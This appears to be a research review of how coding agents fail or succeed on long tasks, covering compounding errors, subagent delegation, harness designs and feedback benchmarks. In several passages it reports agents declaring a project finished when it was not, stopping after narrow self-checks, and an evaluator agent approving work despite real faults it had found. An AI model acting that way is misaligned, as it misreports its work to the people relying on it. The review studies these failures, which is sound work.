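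Zhao argues that a falling curve does not show that the failure rate falls within each task. Suppose half of tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on 24% of four-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 36%, because the easy tasks provide most of the successes. The failure rate seems to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that when METR's slope $\beta$ is below 1, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

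Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's repeated runs on the same METR task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the variation in outcomes is therefore between tasks. Using the repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, and the estimates for several of the stronger agents suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one, which was not true in Zhao's own experiments. METR's curve can still describe how often agents complete tasks of a given length, but it can't show how errors accumulate during a task.

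### Success from 76% to 52% in 23,392 runs

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) directly measured how success falls with task length. It used 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by the estimated time a human would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, single-attempt success averaged 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of five to thirty minutes, 50.5% on tasks of thirty minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

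The small rise at the end suggests that the time a person needs for these tasks is not a good measure of how long they are for an agent. The results by type of work support this: partial-credit scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while scores in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person the same time.

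They also conclude that success falls faster than $p^n$, but their data don't establish this. The calculation assumes that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks four times as long, and it uses two of the weaker models as examples. Mistral Nemo passed 53.5% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass 28.6% of medium ones, but it passed 12.1%. Under the same assumptions, six of the ten models fall below the prediction on medium tasks, but eight exceed it on long ones. DeepSeek V3, for example, passed 84.8% of long tasks, while the formula predicts about 74%.

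Khanal and colleagues also cite GLM-4.5 Air's results as a sign that errors persist from step to step. The share of its runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But few earlier steps could have caused the first subtask to fail, so a simpler explanation is that it was harder in the longer tasks. The harness also stopped runs that reached a limit on steps or input tokens, which may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

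The study is more useful as a warning about using short-task scores to compare models. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%. On the very long ones, Qwen3 30B passed 34.3% and Llama passed 54.5%. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the short-task scores alone.

### Errors that agents repair and errors that nobody notices

Real agents can do better than $p^n$ because they can repair many of their errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs step by step. In the software engineering runs, taken from SWE-bench, a step that followed a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time. At that rate, about 43% of average-length runs (28 steps) would contain no mistakes, and only those could succeed without repair. The agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76%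 of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the environment, where a failing test or an error report reveals what the agent overlooked.

Rahman and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs showed the opposite pattern. Agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute this to poorer feedback, but the tasks differ in other ways too, so feedback is probably not the whole explanation.

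A step was also much more likely to be wrong if it followed a mistake, with error rates of 40.4% in software engineering and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench. Part of that increase may reflect hard tasks, on which every step is more error-prone, but it also suggests that agents often fail to recover immediately. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct, so checking only the final step would have missed the problem.

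Noticing an error isn't enough if the agent keeps the belief that caused it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so going back to an earlier state would have led to the same failure. These are the repeated errors that make retries almost useless in the calculation above. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often repair works in general.

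Unnoticed errors have more time to spread in a long task. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that in long workflows across several computer applications, high-level mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60.0% surfaced only at the last step.

In coding, an unnoticed error, such as a wrong rule for rounding prices, can pass the tests for the feature that introduced it and still break a feature built later. Errors like this can make a real chain of tasks succeed less often than $p^n$ predicts. If an agent passes 95% of short tasks, the formula gives it a 50% chance of completing about 14 in a row. If 3% of those passes also leave a hidden defect that breaks later work, that number drops to about 8. A benchmark that starts every task from a clean copy of the project would give the agent the same score with or without these defects, because no later task uses the code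 it leaves behind.

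## What does a score show when the agent can delegate the work?

The compounding formula treats an agent as one worker going through a chain of steps. Many agents can now start subagents, so a pass may mean that the lead agent did the work, one subagent did, or a dozen subagents each did a little. The hidden tests run only the finished code, so the score is the same in every case.

### Handing over a task and splitting it up

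Suppose the owner of an online shop wants it to sell in several currencies instead of one. The agent has to change how the shop stores prices, then how it calculates tax from them, then how it handles refunds, which must use the exchange rate from the day of purchase. Say the work takes forty changes, most of which build on earlier ones.

If a lead agent passes the whole request to one subagent and returns the result, the task is as long as before. The subagent has to make all forty changes and build on its own early decisions, so a pass is good evidence that it can do long work. It is almost no evidence about the lead agent, which only wrote one message and read one reply, and a much weaker model could have done that. A pass shows that the pair can do the task, which is all the shop's owner needs to know. But it would be wrong to credit the lead agent's model with the forty changes, unless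 both agents run on the same model.

Suppose the owner wants the same accessibility labels on twelve unrelated pages, and the lead agent gives each page to a different subagent. The longest chain has about three steps (divide up the pages, label one, and combine the results), so the task is big but not long. A pass shows that the subagents can do short jobs, that the lead agent noticed the pages were independent, and that together they can get through a lot of work. The run didn't test whether any of them can keep a long series of changes consistent.

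Independent jobs can still fail, but a mistake on one page can't affect another, and the lead agent can have the faulty page redone without changing the others.

Most real projects fall somewhere in between. The lead agent could split the currency work too, with one subagent for prices, one for tax and one for refunds. It would first have to decide how the shop stores a price and what each part can expect from the others. All the later work depends on those decisions, so a lead agent that gets them right has done some of the hardest long-horizon work, and its subagents' jobs are short. If the task description already contains the decisions, as many SWE-bench Pro descriptions do, the lead agent hasn't done that work.

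### A million steps, one model call at a time

A task can be split until each worker does only one step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution themselves did well up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

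For every move, Meyerson and colleagues' system makes several fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system accepts an answer when it is three votes ahead of any other, then passes its position on to the calls for the next move. It throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often come from confused reasoning.

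Suppose a single answer is right with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the system waits for a lead of $k$ votes, it picks the right move with probability

$$P(\text{move correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, about what Meyerson and colleagues saw for short answers, a run of a million moves without voting is almost certain to fail. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives the run a 35% chance of being perfect, and requiring a lead of three gives it a 99.9% chance. The actual run had no errors. Voting replaces the checker in the retry calculation, except that nobody has to know the right answer. Like retrying, it works only if the errors are mostly random. One of the million steps took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

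Each move depends on the position left by the one before, so the chain is a million steps long. But the only thing a worker needs to know about earlier moves is the current position of the disks, which fits in a line of text, so a fresh worker can take over after any move without loss. *LEAD* (2026), a later study that uses the same puzzle, describes this kind of handover as a way to stop errors from building up through the context.

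The result therefore shows that a system can complete a long chain of steps when the steps are simple and easy to compare. Because no call to GPT-4.1 mini made more than one move, the result is not evidence that the model can carry out a long task.

All of this was possible because the decomposition was known. The researchers had fixed the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, and the system could compare answers to each step character by character. Coding tasks rarely meet these conditions. Two correct patches rarely match, nobody knows at the start how many steps there will be, and the project's files don't record why the agent chose one design over another. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with one, and say that their experiment tests only the first. They also tried letting agents find the decomposition themselves, on multiplication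 of large numbers, and call the early results promising. They consider it an open question whether there are important problems that nobody can decompose this way.

### How much subagents add on average

On a coding task, the agent usually has to decide for itself how to divide the work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured how much dividing the work helps when the task is to build a whole program or library from scratch. They randomly selected 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, ten from each difficulty level.

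The first benchmark, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), gives the agent a written specification of a Python library, including its functions and usage examples, and requires it to produce the complete package. Hidden tests import the package and call its functions. The best agents passed fewer than 40% of the tests when the benchmark appeared, but *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3%.

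Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) introduced the second benchmark, ProgramBench, to test whether agents can make decisions about software architecture. The agent gets a reference program, which it can run but not take apart, and the program's documentation. It then has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests compare the new program's output, exit code and files with those of the reference program. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg.

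Lyu and colleagues ran both benchmarks in Codex, with a single-agent and a multi-agent setup. The multi-agent prompt had one more sentence, allowing the agent to delegate independent parts of the task "when useful". The lead agent decided how many subagents to start and what to give them, and could run up to 20 at once in the same folder. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished program passes.

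| Benchmark and model | Alone | With subagents | Cost compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Subagents raised the average score by about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and when Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the sign of the gain changed on 10 of the 30 tasks. More than half of the 4.7-point gain for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from a single task, on which the agent passed 13% of the tests alone and 88% with subagents. The median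 gain for that model was 1.5 points.

Agents with subagents took an early lead over single agents on NL2Repo but not on ProgramBench. After five minutes on NL2Repo, they had passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for single agents. NL2Repo's tests call each part of the library separately, so parts that subagents write in parallel start passing tests immediately. On ProgramBench, no test can pass until an agent has joined the parts into a working program. A high ProgramBench score is therefore better evidence that the parts fit together than a high NL2Repo score is.

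*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, reports similar results on a different kind of work. The company had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written product descriptions, and browser agents tested each application by clicking through it. Each model worked both alone and as the leader of a team with up to five subagents at a time, at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting.

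Only one of the four differences between team and single-agent scores was statistically significant. At medium effort, GPT 6 Sol scored 77.6% alone and 84.9% with a team, a gain of 7.3 points (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4). At maximum effort, the team added 1.4 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.3 points lower with a team at medium effort and 3.4 points higher at maximum. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. With more effort, GPT 6 Sol alone scored 89%, a larger gain than the team produced, though at a higher price. The other three results don't rule out a benefit, since the interval for Opus at maximum effort extends to 8.3 points and each setup ran only once.

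*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for teams. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, teams of GPT-5.6 agents in a very simple harness beat single agents, at three to seven times the cost. The gains were largest on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on hard ones. This may be partly because the single agents here gave up early. The one built on GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort, made only about 20 tool calls per task, which is very few for rebuilding a program.

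### Agents that stop too early

Stopping early also explains some of the biggest gains on hard tasks. Atlas, a hard ProgramBench task, is a tool for managing the structure of databases. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, and with subagents it reached 77%. The subagents ran the reference program on many inputs and reported what it did, but the lead agent wrote all of the final code, so the gain isn't strong evidence for dividing up the coding.

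Lyu and colleagues then tried a single agent with a short instruction added to its prompt: explore everything the reference program can do before writing any code, and check each recorded behaviour before finishing. That agent reached 75%. Its runs cost $3.80 on average, compared with $2.20 for a single agent without the instruction and $31 for a team. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without the instruction, and subagents added only two points.

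To see how single agents stop, the researchers read 17 GPT-5.6 Sol runs on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped soon after one of its own checks had passed, and the checks were often narrow. On another database tool, the agent never tested its program against a working database.

Across sixteen hard tasks, subagents added an average of 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 for GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The added sentence raised scores by 6.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.8 for GPT-6 Sol, but lowered them by 1.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer models already do the checking that older ones skipped. GPT-6.1 Sol worked about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping, which supports this explanation.

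For GPT-5.6 Sol, the median gain from the added sentence was only 1.3 points, so a handful of tasks like atlas account for most of the average gain. More checking also didn't go with larger gains. Teams gained the most with GPT-5.6 Sol, where they compared their program with the reference program only slightly more often than single agents did (a median of 17 times against 15). They gained the least with GPT-6.1 Sol, where they made 56 comparisons against 19. The choice of what to check probably matters more than the number of checks.

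One task also accounts for much of the decline. On quinn, a networking program, GPT-6.1 Sol's team scored 28 points below the single agent, partly because one subagent's code made every connection wait 30 seconds. Without quinn, the average gain from subagents is 4.9 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 8.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On six of the sixteen tasks, subagents added 8 to 10 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Any one of those gains could be noise, but they are probably not all noise.

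A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave a similar result. The model's average score on ten ProgramBench tasks rose from 90.7% to 95.5% with subagents. Nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks, whose scores each rose by 13 to 19 points.

### Old context and tangled code

A subagent's fresh context can help even when the work isn't split up. To test this, Lyu and colleagues ran single agents on three hard tasks until their scores had almost stopped rising, after 8 to 12 hours. One agent then continued from the existing code in its old session. Another started from the same code but got a new session every three hours, with the files but none of the earlier conversation. Neither agent had subagents.

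The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks with two models each), but with GPT-5.6 Sol the lead was less than a point. Only one comparison ended with a clear difference. In it, GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding delta, a program that displays the differences between files. Its notes listed one unfinished item, the colouring of program code, and the resumed agent spent nearly all of the next hour on that. Only one of the 173 failing tests involved colouring, and the agent passed no new tests. Two fresh sessions read the manual, tried many other features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests in their first hour.

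Long-horizon reliability includes keeping a sensible overview of the work after ten hours. An agent that keeps starting subagents gets some of the benefit of a fresh session, and the final score won't show that the lead agent's own view of the work is out of date.

Teams also split their code into smaller pieces. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while a team used 22 files. At equal cost, the team passed 84% of the tests and the single agent 75%, and giving the single agent fresh sessions did not close the gap. The researchers think the better-organised code helped, but they observed only a correlation. On lightningcss, a tool that shrinks web style sheets, the single agent also wrote one big file but scored about the same as the team.

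Splitting a task can do harm when its parts depend on each other. In one extra run, agents had to rebuild the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The lead agent wrote the core and gave each standard library to a different subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions are currently running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them needed that missing connection. The lead agent had treated dependent parts as independent, and the mistake showed up in ProgramBench's tests because they run the whole program.

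### Replacing the subagents with much weaker ones

To find out what subagents contribute, one can run them on a weaker model and see whether the score falls. Gu and Lin (2026) did this in *Delegent* to save money. Delegent is a harness built on Claude Code in which an expensive frontier model leads and a small model runs all the subagents. The lead agent has a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. The lead was GPT-6.1 Sol, and the subagents ran on either Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop.

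On 50 DeepSWE tasks, the frontier model solved 29 without the small models, 29 with Qwen's help and 30 with MiniCPM's. With Qwen, its cost per task fell 67%, from $2.11 to $0.70. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in the solve rate, but the results on samples from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were just as close. Over all 175 tasks, the frontier model solved 138 without the small models, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM.

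When the small models worked alone on 30 of the DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM solved none. A subagent that can't complete any task alone is very unlikely to be responsible for the long chain of changes in the tasks that the pair completes. The subagents did short jobs, such as finding the relevant code, reading files and running tests, and the lead agent edited code about as often as it had before. So a pass in this setup is fairly good evidence about the lead agent, even though the subagents made most of the model calls.

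The result depends on which model writes the code. When Gu and Lin removed the instruction, the frontier model solved 22 of the 50 tasks with MiniCPM's help, seven fewer than it solved alone. On ProgramBench, Samway and colleagues also found that cheap subagents raised the team's score when they explored the reference program, but lowered it below the lead model's solo score when they wrote code. When the subagents ran on the same strong model as the lead, delegating only exploration and planning scored as well as delegating everything, at half the cost.

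On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the project's layout and function outlines, subagents instead helped most when they wrote the code. The outlines may divide the writing into separate short jobs, which would explain the result. But Samway and colleagues used only 16 Commit0 tasks, and agents already solve most of them.

A benchmark table seldom shows how an agent divided the work, and the same prompt can lead to very different divisions. In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents, only two of which wrote any of the program. On four hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote between 42% and 72% of the final lines. Even a score for a model on its own may include delegated work. In ordinary Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol started subagents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks without being asked, and they accounted for 53% of its cost. Its result of 29 tasks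 solved without the small models therefore already included subagents' work.

For the newer models in these studies, delegation is a weak reason to dismiss an average score. Removing the subagents would usually lower the score by a few points, and the model could do most of the work in one session. Delegation is a stronger reason for doubt with older models and on single hard tasks, where a team can reach 77% when one agent working alone would have reached 47%.

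Even a high score without subagents would not settle whether the agent is reliable, because these percentages count passed tests, not finished programs. Lyu and colleagues chose that measure because ProgramBench's own measures, which count programs that pass all or nearly all of their tests, are zero for nearly every run on the hard tasks.

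## Which model weaknesses can a harness make up for?

Besides starting subagents, a harness can trim old context, keep a plan or a progress file, send the agent back to work when it stops, have a second agent judge the result, or show the agent its test results and let it try again. Each of these makes up for a different weakness in the model. Some also divide the work into such small pieces that a run of several hours is little harder for the model than a run of ten minutes.

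### Clearing out old context

When the context window is full, a run can't continue unless the harness removes something. Long before the window is full, models also recall its contents less accurately as the amount of text grows, which Anthropic calls context rot.

To shorten the model's context, a harness can replace old tool results, such as a file the agent read forty calls ago, with short stubs, which is the option that takes the least compute. It can also have the model summarise the older part of the session and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Or it can end the session and start a fresh agent with a handover note.

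Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, measured what such parts contribute separately. They built a harness with a fixed basic loop and changed its other components one at a time. They ran it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and with Mistral Medium 3.5, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model and benchmark, they tried five ways of handling context, including doing nothing, at four window sizes from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One further setting removed the planning support, and another removed the specialised tools. This gave 22 settings for each of the eight model-benchmark pairs, or 176 in all.

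On SWE-bench Verified, context management raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points with the smallest context window and 2.7 points with the largest. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8 across the same range. Most of the gain came from preventing overflow. Without management, 78.7% of the SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. With management, none did, and the agents worked in much the same way but for longer. With the smallest window, most of the unmanaged runs ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code.

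The study also compared a strategy that deleted old tool results for good with one that stored them and gave the agent a tool to fetch them back. Average success differed by less than half a point, and in more than half of the settings that offered the tool, no agent ever used it. If the tasks had depended on many details from early in the run, deleting old results should have lowered the success rate. In most coding work, though, forgetting a file's contents does little harm because the agent can often read the file again. The result fits the view that most SWE-bench Verified tasks are a long search followed by a short change.

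### Plans and progress files

An agent that starts with a fresh context has to find out what is already done and what comes next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many context windows, could not build a production-quality web app from a request like "build a clone of claude.ai". Often the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot was finished and declare the whole job done.

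Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write things down. It expanded the request into a list of more than 200 features, each marked as failing. It also created a progress log, a script that starts the app, and a repository that records every version of the code. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, go through what each later session does:

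1. Read the progress log.
2. Start the app and check that it still works.
3. Choose exactly one feature that doesn't pass yet.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.

The harness keeps starting new sessions, each with an empty context, until every feature passes. The feature list is a JSON file because the models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

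This harness turns one large project into a couple of hundred small jobs. The finished app doesn't prove that the model can keep track of a large project, since no session had to. But the jobs aren't fully independent, because the code accumulates and the two-hundredth feature has to fit design decisions from earlier sessions. The list can also do damage because, as Prabaker and Wilson say, the first session could commit all the later ones to a mistaken design.

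Fan and colleagues tested a smaller version of the same idea, within a single run. The model wrote a plan and updated it as it went, and the harness showed it the current plan before every step. For the smallest model, this raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without a plan, half of that model's runs ended within about five turns, and 69% ended before it had edited anything. With a plan, the median run lasted 40 turns and only 28% ended without an edit. The plan therefore seems to have helped more by preventing the model from stopping early than by keeping it on task.

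The 120-billion-parameter model gained no accuracy from the plan. For Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral Medium 3.5, success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, well within chance variation. But their costs fell by about 30%, mainly because the agents spent less time rechecking fixes they had already made. Fan and colleagues tested planning only with the largest context window and ran each task once, so plans might still help strong models when context is scarce or tasks are much longer.

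Specialised tools helped some models and hindered others. When Fan and colleagues removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only a command line, the smallest model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, while the largest model's rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at about half the cost. Without the tools, Mistral Medium 3.5 lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained nearly 7 on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line.

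### Sending the agent back to work

Agents often stop before the work is finished, as the ProgramBench runs showed. The simplest remedy is a loop that gives the agent the same prompt again. Prabaker and Wilson trace its popularity to Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" technique of July 2025. In one version, a plugin for Claude Code, the harness sends the agent back to the task when it tries to stop. The loop ends when the agent states that it has met an agreed condition, or after a maximum number of rounds.

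In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used a loop with no exit. Over two weeks in early 2026, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but it relies on an existing compiler for one part of the startup code on standard PC processors.

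The loop is a few lines of code. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent that keeps going needs a way to tell what is still wrong. He says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Compilers suit this approach because good test suites for them already exist. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one.

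The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is a single task. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled. This gave the agents separate bugs to work on again. The method worked only because a finished program that does the same job already existed, and most projects don't have one.

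The loop didn't fix every weakness. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting code that did so. He reports that things still broke frequently when he tried to improve the compiler further. The agents also never got the startup code within Linux's 32-kilobyte limit; it came out at more than 60 kilobytes.

### A second agent to judge the work

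An agent that decides when it is finished has to judge its own work, and agents tend to do so generously. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, Anthropic describes a harness in which a separate agent judges the work.

A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product description. A generator writes the code one feature at a time. Before work starts on a feature, the generator and an evaluator together set the criteria for counting it as done. They set 27 criteria for the level editor of one game. Once the code is written, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. If the result falls short on any of four measures, such as functionality or code quality, the evaluator sends the generator a list of faults.

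A separate evaluator isn't strict by default. In early runs, it found real problems, decided they were minor, and approved the work. The developer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. Anthropic's argument for using a separate evaluator is that making one demanding is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

The demonstration was a program for making retro video games, built with Claude Opus 4.5. A single agent produced something that looked right, but the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. With the full harness, the game was playable. Prabaker and Wilson report that this run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent. This is only one example, and the developer judged it himself. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the two runs weren't building the same product. A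 single agent with a much larger budget might have found the broken keyboard controls too.

The changes to this harness as the models improved are more informative. The November version used fresh sessions, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 started wrapping up its work as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the developer replaced the fresh sessions with compaction. (In the talk, Prabaker puts this change one model later.) With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into features. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program, and the evaluator checked the program only after each complete build.

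Anthropic concludes that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about something the model can't manage alone, and an assumption that was right for one model can be wrong for the next. Two finished apps can therefore be very different evidence of a model's abilities. An app built one feature per session shows that the model can do short jobs, while a coherent two-hour build is stronger evidence of sustained work. Opus 4.6 still needed the evaluator, which found that users of the music program couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. But the evaluator couldn't hear the music, which human listeners thought was poor.

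### The same idea in a matched test

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) tested a similar division of labour on benchmarks with fixed tasks. A manager, which has no access to the computer, keeps a written record of what the task requires, what is finished and what the agents have learned. In each round, the manager describes one subtask, an executor carries it out in a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the actual files or screen without being able to change them. The manager marks something as done only if the auditor has confirmed it. After each round, the harness discards everything else the executor did or thought.

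In the fairest comparisons, the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, ran in Claude Code with and without this layer. On WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, the layer raised the share of tasks passed from 51.8% to 80.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the share rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Ma and colleagues also report an increase from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks. But the baseline there is a published score for an agent that operated the computer differently, so the harness may not account for the whole increase.

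Some of the improvement on WeaveBench might come from doing more work, since the harness used 2.3 times as many tokens there. But extra work can't be the whole explanation, because on Terminal-Bench the harness used 24% fewer tokens and still scored higher. The layer adds the written record, the fresh contexts and the auditor all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Detailed results for 17 of the WeaveBench tasks, all involving games, suggest that the harness helps mainly when the plain agent fails almost completely. Plain Claude Code with Qwen scored 0.04 or less out of 1 on six of these tasks, and the harness raised those scores to between 0.30 and 0.92. On the other eleven, the average was 0.81 without the harness and 0.82 with it. In a task outside this group, the plain agent kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The harness recorded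 that this route was blocked, and later executors collected the missing information instead.

Gains were smaller where a task depended on one hard step, such as a piece of mathematics, and scores fell in a few categories of short analytical tasks. Ma and colleagues say that auditing can catch a wrong answer and prompt another attempt, but "cannot supply a capability that the model does not possess".

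### StaminaBench: 100 requests in a row

The evaluator and the auditor both work from the task description, so they can misread it just as the other agents can. A benchmark can offer better feedback by sharing the results of the tests that decide the score. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference those results make.

The agent first writes a small server, a program that stores records and answers requests from other software. One of the servers tracks coffee batches and subscriptions. The agent then gets 100 change requests, one after another, each with five or six changes, such as adding a field, renaming a type of record or computing a new total. It keeps building on its own code, which can grow to about 6,000 lines. After each request, hidden tests check the whole server, and the run ends at the first request the agent can't get right. The score is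 the number of turns passed, counting the first version of the server as one.

Sobal and colleagues ran these 20 scenarios with seven open-weight models and six harnesses. Three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenHands and a modified mini-SWE-agent) ran with every model. The other three came from model makers, and each ran only with its maker's models.

Without test feedback, every model failed very early, even though the instructions contained everything the agent needed to pass and told it to test its own work. The best combination of model and harness, GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent, passed an average of 6.2 turns. Four of the seven models averaged less than 1.5 turns in every harness.

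A typical failure was a small lapse, such as a server that accepted empty fields when the instructions said those fields must never be empty. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents attend less to the instructions as the context grows. That may be true of the longer runs, but it can't explain much of this result, because most of the models failed before much context had accumulated.

In the main experiment, the agent got two retries per turn and a detailed report of what had failed. All 26 combinations of model and harness improved, and GLM-5 in OpenCode passed almost 13 times as many turns as it had without feedback. The report for the coffee server, for instance, named the field that should have rejected an empty value and gave both the server's reply and the expected one. Sobal and colleagues also tried two retries with a report that said only that something was wrong. The averages for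 the two strongest models in OpenCode are:

| Model | No retries | Two retries, told only that something failed | Two retries, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4.5 turns | 10.7 turns | 57.0 turns |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.1 turns | 2.8 turns | 39.4 turns |

Most of the improvement comes from the information in the report rather than the extra attempts. By a rough calculation that treats every turn as equally hard, GLM-5 fails about 18% of turns without retries. If its errors were random, two retries would cut that to $0.18^3$, or 0.6%. With the bare report, the failure rate is still about 8.5%, so the agent must often have repeated its mistake or failed to find it. With the detailed report, the rate is about 1.2%. More retries help up to a total of about five attempts and very little after that.

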